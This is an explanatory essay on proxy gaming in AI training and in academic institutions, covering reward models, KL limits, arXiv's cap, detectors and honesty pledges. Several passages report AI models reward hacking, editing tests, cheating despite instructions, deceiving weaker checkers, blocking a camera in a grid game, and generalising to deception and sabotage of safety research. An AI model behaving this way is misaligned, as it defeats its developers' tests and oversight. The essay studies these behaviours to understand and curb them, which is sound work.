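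DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 lists process reward models among the methods it tried unsuccessfully in training. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right. It also reported that using a model to score the steps led to reward hacking. DeepSeek instead rewarded R1's mathematics on final answers. An earlier DeepMind comparison on school mathematics (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that rewarding only answers produced about as many correct answers as rewarding steps did. But good reasoning behind those answers required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback.

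Legibility training rewards solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues described a version of it in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (OpenAI, 2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then rewarded a larger model for solutions that the verifier accepted. These had to be correct when the larger model played the "helpful prover" and incorrect when it played the "sneaky prover". The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

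The sneaky prover directly tests the signalling condition, because it shows how hard it is to make a wrong solution look right to this particular checker. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under a time limit got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When OpenAI instead trained a model only to be correct, people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking its solutions as they did checking those of a less heavily trained model. But training the helpful prover to be legible improved its accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone.

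A third approach deals with plans whose rewards come later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA (2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer who judges in advance whether the action is a good idea. Similarly, some journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone has seen the results.

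One of their experiments had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program, with a reward if the program passed. Suppose the program passes 40 per cent of the time with thorough tests and 95 per cent with trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it credits them with the later pass. Under MONA, the later pass doesn't count towards the first step, so if an overseer scores thorough tests at 0.8 and trivial ones at 0.1, training favours thorough tests. In the experiment, ordinary training did produce trivial tests, and MONA avoided this.

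In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid game was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in others. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which re-examines this game, reports gaming rates of 91.5 per cent with ordinary training and zero with MONA. But the original overseer had perfect knowledge of the game. In small trials with overseers that had to learn what to approve, the best learned overseer also prevented gaming, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the perfect overseer.

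MONA also doesn't prevent all gaming. An agent can still exploit a flaw within a single step, and if the overseer bases approval on how similar actions turned out, the agent again has an incentive to game the outcome. And MONA keeps the agent from learning good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee, which might have included AlphaGo's Move 37.

### Convincing but wrong

An explanation is also a proxy, and how much that matters depends on the goal. In a course, the teacher mostly wants students to be able to explain the material. For a conference, an explanation shows that the author understands the theorem, but not that the theorem is true or important. Developers mostly want correct answers, and a language model can write a confident explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

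In training, the signalling condition therefore has to be that the checker accepts explanations of right answers much more often than explanations of wrong ones, and continues to do so as the model improves. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 90 per cent of accepted answers are right. If training teaches the model to get half of its wrong answers accepted, the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 64 per cent, although the model is no worse at the task and its average reward has gone up.

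Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported such an effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on rewards meant to reflect human approval and gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems.

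Other researchers later reviewed the code and reported serious bugs, which had made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they did not find the effect. The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training makes models misleading.

The evidence is clearer that training can make a model better at misleading people when the reward favours it. OpenAI rewarded its sneaky prover for deception, and people became worse at judging the model's solutions as training progressed. Newer evidence of unintended persuasion comes mainly from AI judges. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiment, for example, AI judges accepted invented policies, but a careful human expert might not have.

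### Who can do the checking

Most of these checks need someone who knows the subject, and such people are scarce. STOC listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026. Watching one video for each would take its reviewers 555 to 833 hours in total, or roughly six to eight hours per committee member.

| Check | Cost | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Author's video | Preparing and recording a talk; 20–30 minutes to watch | Researchers in the field |
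| Questions about three papers | Reading the papers, plus a longer interview | Faculty close to the candidate's subject |
| Oral exam by people | About $21 a student, for two graders at $25 an hour | Instructors or trained assistants |
| Spoken exam by AI | Up to about $3.40 for 30 minutes, plus four to eight hours to write the exam | A model, with an instructor to review grades |
| Typed exam by AI | About $0.27 an attempt | A model, with an instructor to review grades |
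| Version history | Time to read it, and some of the student's privacy | The teacher |
| Rewards for steps | Hundreds of thousands of labels in OpenAI's experiment | People who can follow the mathematics, then a reward model |
| Legibility training | About half of the gain in accuracy | A small model |
| MONA | Good plans that the overseer can't foresee | An overseer who can judge a plan before its results |

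Human-run oral exams cost $21 each, so examining the 100,000 attempts in a modest training run would cost about $2.1 million, compared with $27,000 for the typed AI exam. Developers therefore usually have to use a model as the examiner, despite the weaknesses of LLM judges.

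## Limits on submissions and on optimisation

An evaluator with too few people to check everything can also limit how much they have to check. This can reduce gaming even though it doesn't fix the proxy. Someone with fewer attempts is less likely to hit on one that scores well for the wrong reasons, and each item gets more of the evaluator's attention.

Suppose a conference has 1,000 hours for reviewing and receives 500 papers, 300 of them weak. Reviewers can spend two hours on each paper, and they accept 5 per cent of the weak ones, or 15. Then AI brings in another 500 weak papers. Reviewers now have one hour per paper and accept 15 per cent of the weak ones, or 120. Doubling the submissions has increased the number of weak papers accepted eightfold. Even a limit that kept a random half of the 1,000 papers would cut that number to 20, though it would also exclude half of the good papers.

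### arXiv's cap

On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv began limiting everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Moderators had previously decided for themselves when to restrict a prolific submitter (Gault, 2026, in 404 Media). Announcing the rule for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called it a stopgap while the server improves its moderation and works out good practice for authors who use AI.

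arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The latest month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards, but it says that many recent submissions do not. It complains of thin papers and of single studies sliced into several. In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors send in many poor papers, and that other people's work can wait days or weeks as a result.

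The cap counts only the person who submits a paper, not the co-authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. Avasthi (2026), in a post she drafted with help from the chatbot Claude, objects that a paper mill can rotate submitters too, so the cap mostly misses the people causing the problem. It does affect others, such as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work or a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected submissions also count, which gives authors a reason to hold back borderline work.

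These drawbacks are real, but a mill also faces obstacles to rotating submitters. Since January 2026 a new author has needed an endorsement from an established one, and since May arXiv has threatened a year's ban for submitting AI slop. Each extra account therefore takes some effort to set up and can be lost. Avasthi would prefer arXiv to target the few authors responsible, and to give faster treatment to papers that link their claims to data, code and version histories. But moderators have to read those authors' papers to find them, and arXiv is short of moderators' time. Moderators would need less time to check the links if software could do most of the checking.

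arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the month the cap began, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 per cent more than in September, but the rise doesn't show whether the cap worked, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. At the previous two years' average growth rate, about 2.8 per cent a month, arXiv would have received around 41,500 in October. Growth may already have been speeding up, however, so the cap could have held back thousands of papers or almost none.

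A conference deadline also makes that month's total harder to interpret. One version of the call for papers from STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, required authors to put every submission on arXiv before the deadline of 2 November. STOC said elsewhere that the organisers would post the papers, so it is unclear how many authors followed the first instruction. The conference received 1,665 papers, and arXiv's total rose by 1,789. Many of the STOC papers would have gone to arXiv anyway, but the deadline could account for a good part of the rise.

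arXiv could learn more from its own records. It could compare people who used to submit more than twice a month with people who didn't, and check whether co-authors took over the excess. If it had introduced the cap in a few subjects first, the rest would have shown what happens without one. It could also measure how long good papers now wait for a moderator, which matters more to authors than the total.

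### Caps per person and caps on the total

A cap on submissions per person limits how much of the moderators' time one person can take up, but it doesn't limit the total number of submissions. Suppose 20,000 people submit one paper each and 500 people submit eight each, for a total of 24,000. A cap of two per person reduces this to 21,000. If AI then enables another 10,000 people to submit one paper each, the total rises to 31,000 without anyone breaking the rule.

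A cap on submissions also makes people choose what to submit. An author with ten drafts and two slots will probably send her best two, but someone who is gaming the system will send the two most likely to be accepted. The cap therefore improves what he submits only as far as the proxy used to judge it reflects quality.

A cap on the total number of submissions would certainly protect reviewers' time, but somebody would have to decide how to allocate the places. First come, first served would reward speed, which people can gain by using AI. A lottery would encourage people to enter as many papers as they could, unless there was also a cap per person. Choosing the best papers would require the reviewing that the cap was supposed to save.

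STOC allows each person to be an author of at most five submissions to its 2027 meeting. The limit applies to every listed author, so a group can't avoid it by taking turns as the submitter, although it could leave someone's name off a sixth paper. The conference had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. STOC thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules, and it received 1,665.

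At least one person on the STOC list reached the limit, but the limit still allows a large number of submissions. If every paper had three authors, 999 people with five papers each could produce all 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members, so each has about 17 papers to handle, whereas 800 submissions would have meant about eight each.

STOC reports that submissions also rose by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, two other theory conferences, while submissions to ICLR tripled from 20,000 to 60,000. STOC's own submissions rose by 108 per cent, more than at the other theory conferences but less than at ICLR. This doesn't show that its cap failed, since its deadline was later than those of SODA and ITCS and AI tools had improved by then. But a limit of five could have had little effect unless many people had planned to submit more. The video that STOC requires with each paper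 probably discourages more weak submissions than the cap does, because it adds work to every submission, including the first five.

### Limiting the search in training

A developer controls the whole search for high-scoring answers, so she can cap the total amount of search directly. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward, so she can limit the search by choosing a small n. With *early stopping*, she ends training when a trusted measure of quality stops improving, even if the reward is still rising. With a *KL penalty*, she reduces the reward more the further the model moves from its starting point.

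KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. If Q(x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability that the trained model gives it, then

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers and the logarithm is natural. A model that hasn't changed has a KL of 0. One that used to choose evenly between two answers and now always gives the first has a KL of log 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly with the number of answers.

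Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a model moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers had a large reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and used the large model to see whether the answers had really improved. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward followed

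R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL. The constant α reflects how fast true reward rises at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an example. The peak is then at d = 2.

| Answers generated (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
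| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Sixteen answers capture 90 per cent of the possible gain, and 60,000 do about as well as four. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses little by stopping well before it.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the harm from over-optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same KL.

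Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different law, R = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It also used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may be badly wrong for the other. *Direct alignment* methods train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning law fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

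These results come from old and fairly weak models, and a reward model stood in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues warned that the laws might break down once models could actively manipulate the proxy. The frontier models that METR and others have since caught cheating can do that, so the curve is not a reliable way to choose a safe stopping point for them.

Early stopping needs a trusted measure, because the proxy usually keeps rising after true quality has peaked. A stronger AI judge may not be good enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b kept giving higher marks to the model that refused its tasks and cited invented policies, so a developer watching those marks would have continued training. A fixed limit of 500 steps would at least have ended the run before the sharpest rise. Expert marks on a random sample would be better, but a small sample may not show a decline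 until the decline is large.

A developer can also undo a limit by accident. If she stops every training run early but starts a hundred runs with different settings and keeps the one with the highest reward, she is doing best-of-n sampling on whole models. A limit on each run, like arXiv's cap, does not limit the total amount of search.

She can sometimes go further safely by refreshing the proxy, which means pausing at regular distances to collect new human ratings and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that if these pauses divide training into k equal stretches, true reward rises by βd log k. They assume that α and β stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances can be added together, and they didn't test the result. Exam boards do something similar when they write new questions every year.

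### When a KL penalty fails

With a KL penalty, a developer doesn't have to choose a stopping point. The model keeps training until a further gain in reward no longer outweighs the penalty for further divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty worked much like early stopping and gave no higher true reward at a given divergence, though they suspected that other training settings might change this.

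*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. A model can then raise its average reward by producing a few extremely overrated answers while leaving almost all of its other answers unchanged.

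Suppose the chance that the starting model's answer gets a reward of t or more is one in t³. An answer with a reward of 1,000 or more then comes up once in a billion tries. If training makes such answers appear once in a hundred tries, the average reward rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.15. Training could instead make answers with a reward of 100,000 or more appear once in ten thousand tries. This also adds at least 10, but the KL is only about 0.0024. The model can therefore get the same gain with almost no KL penalty by making more extreme errors less often. If the chances fell exponentially instead, as e^(−t), the KL would be about 10 in both cases, so more extreme errors would give the model no advantage.

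Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. The scores from two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text with an extreme score found nothing worth exploiting. To use the best string in 1 per cent of its answers, a model would have needed a KL divergence of 13.35, as much as choosing the best of 1.7 million answers, and its average reward would have risen by only about 0.02.

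Light-tailed errors aren't enough to keep true reward from falling if the errors depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why it fell in the 2022 experiments. The two reward models they tested were fairly small, and they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The safest conclusion is that a KL penalty alone doesn't explain why training on human ratings has worked as well as it has.

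A developer can prevent runaway rewards by capping the reward, as pass-or-fail tests already do. But a cap can distort the goal. For example, an agent that trades shares should try harder to avoid enormous losses than moderate ones, but it has no reason to if both receive the same reward.

Ordinary loopholes remain even with a bounded reward. One of Kwa and colleagues' proofs uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. With a pass-or-fail test, honest solutions and exploits get the same factor. Suppose it is 20:

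| Problem | Honest passes before | Exploits before | Honest passes after | Exploits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30% | 1% | 87% | 3% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 17% |

The penalty keeps exploits from crowding out honest work where honest work was already common. On the hard problem, exploits outnumber honest passes ten to one both at the start and afterwards. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that gaming took hold only on hard problems. Removing exploits from the starting model would help more on the hard problem than a stronger penalty, which would hold back honest passes as much as exploits.

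Any limit on optimisation prevents some useful learning, and it prevents more as the proxy improves. In the best-of-n example, a better reward model with β = 0.125 would move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double its height. A developer who kept the old limit of 147 answers would get only three quarters of the new maximum. A KL penalty also doesn't distinguish a dangerous departure from a brilliant one like AlphaGo's Move 37.

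### Borrowing from machine learning

In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that institutions try the remedies that machine learning uses against *overfitting*, which happens when a model learns the quirks of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. In his view, schools, markets and governments overfit too. As they get better at pursuing a proxy for their goal, results on the goal itself first improve, then level off and finally get worse. He offers his examples of remedies as ideas rather than finished policies.

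Overfitting is an imperfect comparison. A model usually overfits because it has too few examples, so more data helps, but a university that counts publications wouldn't solve its problem by counting ten times as many. People also respond to remedies, which training examples can't do.

Early stopping is the least convincing of his pairings. He proposes a short gap between a call for research proposals and the deadline, so that applicants don't spend a lot of effort on polishing. In machine learning, the developer stops because a separate measure has started to get worse, but a deadline isn't based on any such measure. A chatbot can now produce dozens of drafts in an afternoon, so a short deadline would mainly restrict applicants who write their own.

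Limits on capacity don't transfer well either. Sohl-Dickstein suggests allowing only ten people to work in any lobbying group, by analogy with making a model too small to overfit. But a company could get round that limit by hiring several groups, an option a neural network with a size limit doesn't have. He also mentions increasing capacity instead, since very large models often overfit less than medium-sized ones, but calls it a terrible idea to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing the wrong goal.

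Adding noise works better. Quizzes at random times make cramming less useful, though, as Lazear pointed out, students who find the material hard may give up. Sohl-Dickstein also proposes making job or college offers partly by lottery, with a candidate's chance proportional to 1/(number of top candidates + rank). If there are ten top candidates, moving up from eleventh place to tenth improves a candidate's chance by 5 per cent. Under a strict cut-off at ten, the same move would decide whether the candidate gets an offer, so candidates have much more reason to polish their applications. However, the lottery often passes over the top candidates. With 200 candidates, a single offer would go to one of the top ten only 22 per cent of the time. A lottery among only the candidates close to the cut-off would remove most of the incentive to polish while passing over far fewer top candidates.

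For journals and preprint servers, the most promising remedy from machine learning is a charge that rises steeply with use. *Regularisation* often penalises the square of a model's parameters, so large values are penalised disproportionately. Sohl-Dickstein suggests court fees that rise with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation brings. Applied to papers, a monthly charge of $10 times the square of the number submitted would be $10 for one paper, $40 for two and $1,000 for ten. Avasthi's laboratory could post its three papers at once for $90 instead of waiting a month, while a paper mill would find it expensive to submit in bulk. The charge would burden poor laboratories more than rich ones, and a mill that spread ten papers over ten accounts would pay $100 instead of $1,000. Like arXiv's cap, the charge works only if the server can identify accounts that belong to the same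 business.

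## Penalties, honesty rules and permission

Unlike a cap, which applies to everyone, a penalty requires someone to decide who is gaming, and an honest student can lose her degree if that decision is wrong. Evaluators who want to avoid that risk can appeal to people's honesty instead, or permit the behaviour and ask people to disclose it.

### AI-text detectors and false accusations

In 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected 178 of the 969 papers submitted to its track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track's rules allowed AI for copy-editing but required people to write the paper itself. To enforce this, the conference relied mainly on Pangram, the detector that Gartenberg and colleagues used at Organization Science. The chairs wrote that AI-written text leaves reviewers to do checking that the authors should have done (NeurIPS, 2026).

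Pangram splits a paper into stretches of text, estimates the probability that each contains AI writing, and reports the percentage of stretches it flags. With its usual stretches of 250 to 350 words, 28 per cent of the papers scored 100 per cent. Pangram may flag a long stretch because of a few AI sentences, so the chairs repeated the analysis with stretches of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90 per cent fell from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent. The shorter stretches also made AI-written papers harder to detect. All ten test papers written by ChatGPT scored 100 per cent with long stretches, but only seven scored at least 90 per cent with short ones.

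The chairs combined the scores with other evidence:

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected, normally with no appeal | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | Rejected, normally with no appeal | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | Rejected, normally with no appeal | 22 |
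| 80–90% | None | Rejected unless the authors could show they had followed the rules | 123 |

An author's other submissions are relevant evidence, but the second row allows one mistake to cause another. If the detector wrongly gets one of an author's papers rejected, she cannot appeal the next time one of her papers scores 85 per cent.

Some detectors make such mistakes more often than others. The chairs had GPT-5.5 edit passages from ten papers published in 2022, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted kinds of edit. Ten passages are too few to show much, since a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of such passages would still have about a 6 per cent chance of flagging none of them.

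Larger tests of AI detectors are more reassuring. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on AI versions of them. Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the human passages in every genre, from novels to restaurant reviews. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 per cent, so a complaint about "AI detectors" in general may be true of only some products. These figures make all four detectors look slightly more accurate than they are, because the researchers chose each one's cut-off using the same passages.

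The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 10 per cent of the human fiction. All three caught nearly everything that models wrote from a simple prompt. But when Epoch AI showed a model five passages by a scientist and asked it to imitate her style, Pangram missed 25 per cent of the results and GPTZero missed 24 per cent. Across all the kinds of writing tested, the three detectors missed between 10 and 18 per cent of the imitations. Imitating a style therefore helps some people avoid detection, but the detectors would still catch most people who try it.

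Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many false accusations if few people are guilty. Let p be the share of papers that break the rule, t the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of innocent papers that it flags. The probability that a flagged paper is guilty is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the detector catches 80 per cent of guilty papers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. If 2,000 of 10,000 papers are guilty, it flags 1,600 of them and 80 innocent ones, so 95 per cent of the flagged papers are guilty. If only 200 are guilty, it flags 160 of them and 98 innocent ones, and the share falls to 62 per cent.

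| False-alarm rate | Flagged papers that are guilty, if 20% of all papers are | Flagged papers that are guilty, if 2% of all papers are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 94% |
| 1% | 95% | 62% |
| 10% | 67% | 14% |

False alarms also add up. A student who writes 40 essays honestly, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 33 per cent chance of at least one if the errors are independent. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what rate of false alarms it can accept, such as 0.5 per cent, and set the detector's cut-off to stay below it. In their tests, only Pangram could meet that limit and still catch most AI text.

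AI use at NeurIPS was probably common enough that most flagged text was written by AI. A more serious objection is that AI authorship may be the wrong thing to punish. Jessica Hullman's *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) describes a hypothetical conference where 40 per cent of authors write their own papers, 40 per cent let AI do most of the thinking and writing, and 20 per cent have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. An excellent detector flags the last two groups equally often, so two thirds of flagged papers come from authors who let AI do most of the thinking. Greater accuracy in detecting AI text would not change that share.

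If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as accepting an unacceptable one, a conference should reject a paper only when the chance that it is unacceptable exceeds two thirds. In Hullman's example, that chance is exactly two thirds. If the careful AI users make up 25 per cent of authors instead of 20, and those who write their own papers make up 35 per cent, the chance falls to 62 per cent and the conference should not reject on the flag alone.

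The NeurIPS chairs would reply that their rule banned both kinds of AI-written paper. They concede that careful and careless users are often indistinguishable, and argue that authors who rely heavily on AI should bear the burden of telling them apart. Authors who could appeal had to provide a version history showing the paper before AI use, after AI's most substantial edits, and at submission. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance.

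This kind of appeal can help more than a better detector. Suppose that 90 per cent of the careful users in Hullman's example can produce a convincing history, but only 20 per cent of the careless ones can. If the conference rejects only flagged papers that lack a convincing history, 94 per cent of its rejections will be of careless work, up from 67 per cent. This is a reason to offer the appeal to everyone, including the 178 who normally had no appeal, although faked histories would weaken it.

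A detector also becomes a proxy that people can game once they have a reason to get past it. Authors can run their own papers through Pangram and revise until the score falls, which doesn't improve the research. One commenter on Hullman's post compares this to a protection racket, since even honest authors have a reason to pay for a check in advance. Hullman shares the worry about wasted effort but thinks the flood of questionable papers is currently the bigger threat to science.

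In AI training, penalising detected exploits can teach a model to hide them.

### Pledges and honour codes

A pledge is easy to add to an exam and doesn't require a detector, but the best-known evidence for pledges has not replicated well. In a 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments seemed to cheat less on a set of number puzzles than people who had recalled ten books. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4,674 participants in 19 laboratories for *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, published in 2018. Among people who had a chance to cheat, those given the moral reminder claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles than the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so any benefit of the reminder was tiny.

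A 2012 study reported that people were more honest if they signed a statement of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Governments spent time and money putting the idea into practice. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, found no such effect in six studies with 5,794 people. Their team included all five of the original researchers. The 2012 study's two laboratory experiments had only 101 and 60 participants, whereas the direct replication had 1,235.

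The 2012 paper also included a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who reported their mileage. Kristal and colleagues noticed that the two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which random assignment would almost never produce in groups that large. The data were fabricated. Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect research, says in its post *Clusterfake* that it does not know for sure who fabricated them. The journal has retracted the paper.

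These failures concern moral reminders and the position of a signature. Kristal and colleagues say they do not have enough evidence to judge whether signing a pledge is better than signing nothing. One of their six studies also included people who signed nothing, and it found no difference. Other researchers have tested pledges more directly, with conflicting results.

Corrigan-Gibbs, Cutrell and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses*, randomly assigned about 400 students taking an online exam in India to three groups. One group got no extra instructions. Another typed out a promise not to visit other websites or get help. The third typed out a statement that they understood the consequences of cheating, which could include losing their account and being reported to their college. The researchers looked for copied answers and tracked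 who visited a website they had set up that appeared to offer the solutions.

| Instructions | Students who cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 34.4% |
| Honour code | 25.5% |
| Warning of penalties | 15.5% |

The warning had a statistically significant effect. The honour code did not, but it may still have helped, since a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect. The researchers punished nobody, so the warning worked entirely by changing what students expected. Cheating did not help the cheaters much. None of the copied answers to the open question was correct, and two students submitted a passage about cowbirds from a bird journal because the question had mentioned "risky edges".

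Honesty pledges can increase cheating. *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2024) reports a field experiment on university exams that compared the answers of students sitting next to each other with those of students sitting apart. Under ordinary supervision, at least 7.7 per cent of neighbouring pairs had copied. Signing an honesty declaration doubled cheating, while close monitoring eliminated it. Further experiments suggested that the declaration had weakened the social norm against cheating, perhaps because students who have to promise not to copy conclude that many others do.

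The best evidence for pledges comes from Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. Neither experts nor the public could predict which oaths would work best, so an institution that writes its own pledge cannot assume it will be effective.

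Smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that honesty statements and reminders reduce cheating. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven preregistered studies in which written oaths seemed to reduce dishonesty slightly. The newsletter Bemusings describes two studies in which undergraduates faced questions they could solve only by cheating, and cheated less when briefly reminded of the rules or penalties. *The Effect of An Integrity Statement on Exam Cheating by Accounting Students* finds signs of less cheating in online exams that began with an integrity statement. Its data cover four years that included the pandemic, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

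A good pledge probably has a small benefit, but supervision and credible warnings probably work better. The result of Cagala and colleagues' experiment is a reason to test a pledge on some students before requiring it of everyone.

### Telling a model not to cheat

Developers can put a rule into a model's instructions even more easily than a teacher can hand out a pledge. METR tried this in 2025 on a task that OpenAI's o3 often cheated on. Rogero reproduces the results:

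| Addition to the instructions | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack" | 70% |
| An explanation that researchers would use the work to fight Alzheimer's disease, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

The order of these figures may mean little. The percentages are all multiples of five, which would suggest that METR ran each version 20 times. If so, the difference between 80 and 70 per cent is only two runs, and even the difference between 95 and 70 per cent would not be statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that no wording came close to stopping the cheating.

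Some newer models respond much better to being told not to cheat. In the CheatBench tests described earlier, adding "Don't cheat!" almost stopped GPT-6 Astra from cheating, though it had much less effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The instruction mentioned no penalties, yet it had more effect on Astra than honour codes usually have on students. The tasks differ from METR's, so the results do not measure how much models have improved since o3.

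Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Rogero cites a METR report in which models sometimes ignored instructions not to cheat even though they mentioned those instructions in their reasoning. In the same report, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and the auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successes came from finding a known solution. A developer who relies on a written rule therefore has to test it on the particular model and kind of task.

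If the instructions forbid editing the tests but an attempt that edits them still gets full reward, training makes the model more likely to do what it was told not to do. After thousands of such attempts, it may have learned the broader lesson that it can ignore instructions when doing so earns reward.

### Permission during training

Inoculation prompting removes the conflict by changing the instructions. The developer tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed, and leaves that permission out when people use the finished model. A model that edits the tests during training still earns reward, but it is now following its instructions. Rogero adds that the developer can still use the exploits to find where the reward is weak.

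The technique matters because a model that learns bad behavior on a narrow task can also behave badly on unrelated ones. In earlier experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. One explanation is that the model learns to act like the sort of assistant who would write such code, and who would behave badly elsewhere too.

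In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have the same effect. They studied a model that learned to exploit its rewards during reinforcement learning like that used for Anthropic's products. According to Rogero, learning to do this drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human ratings removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so someone who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

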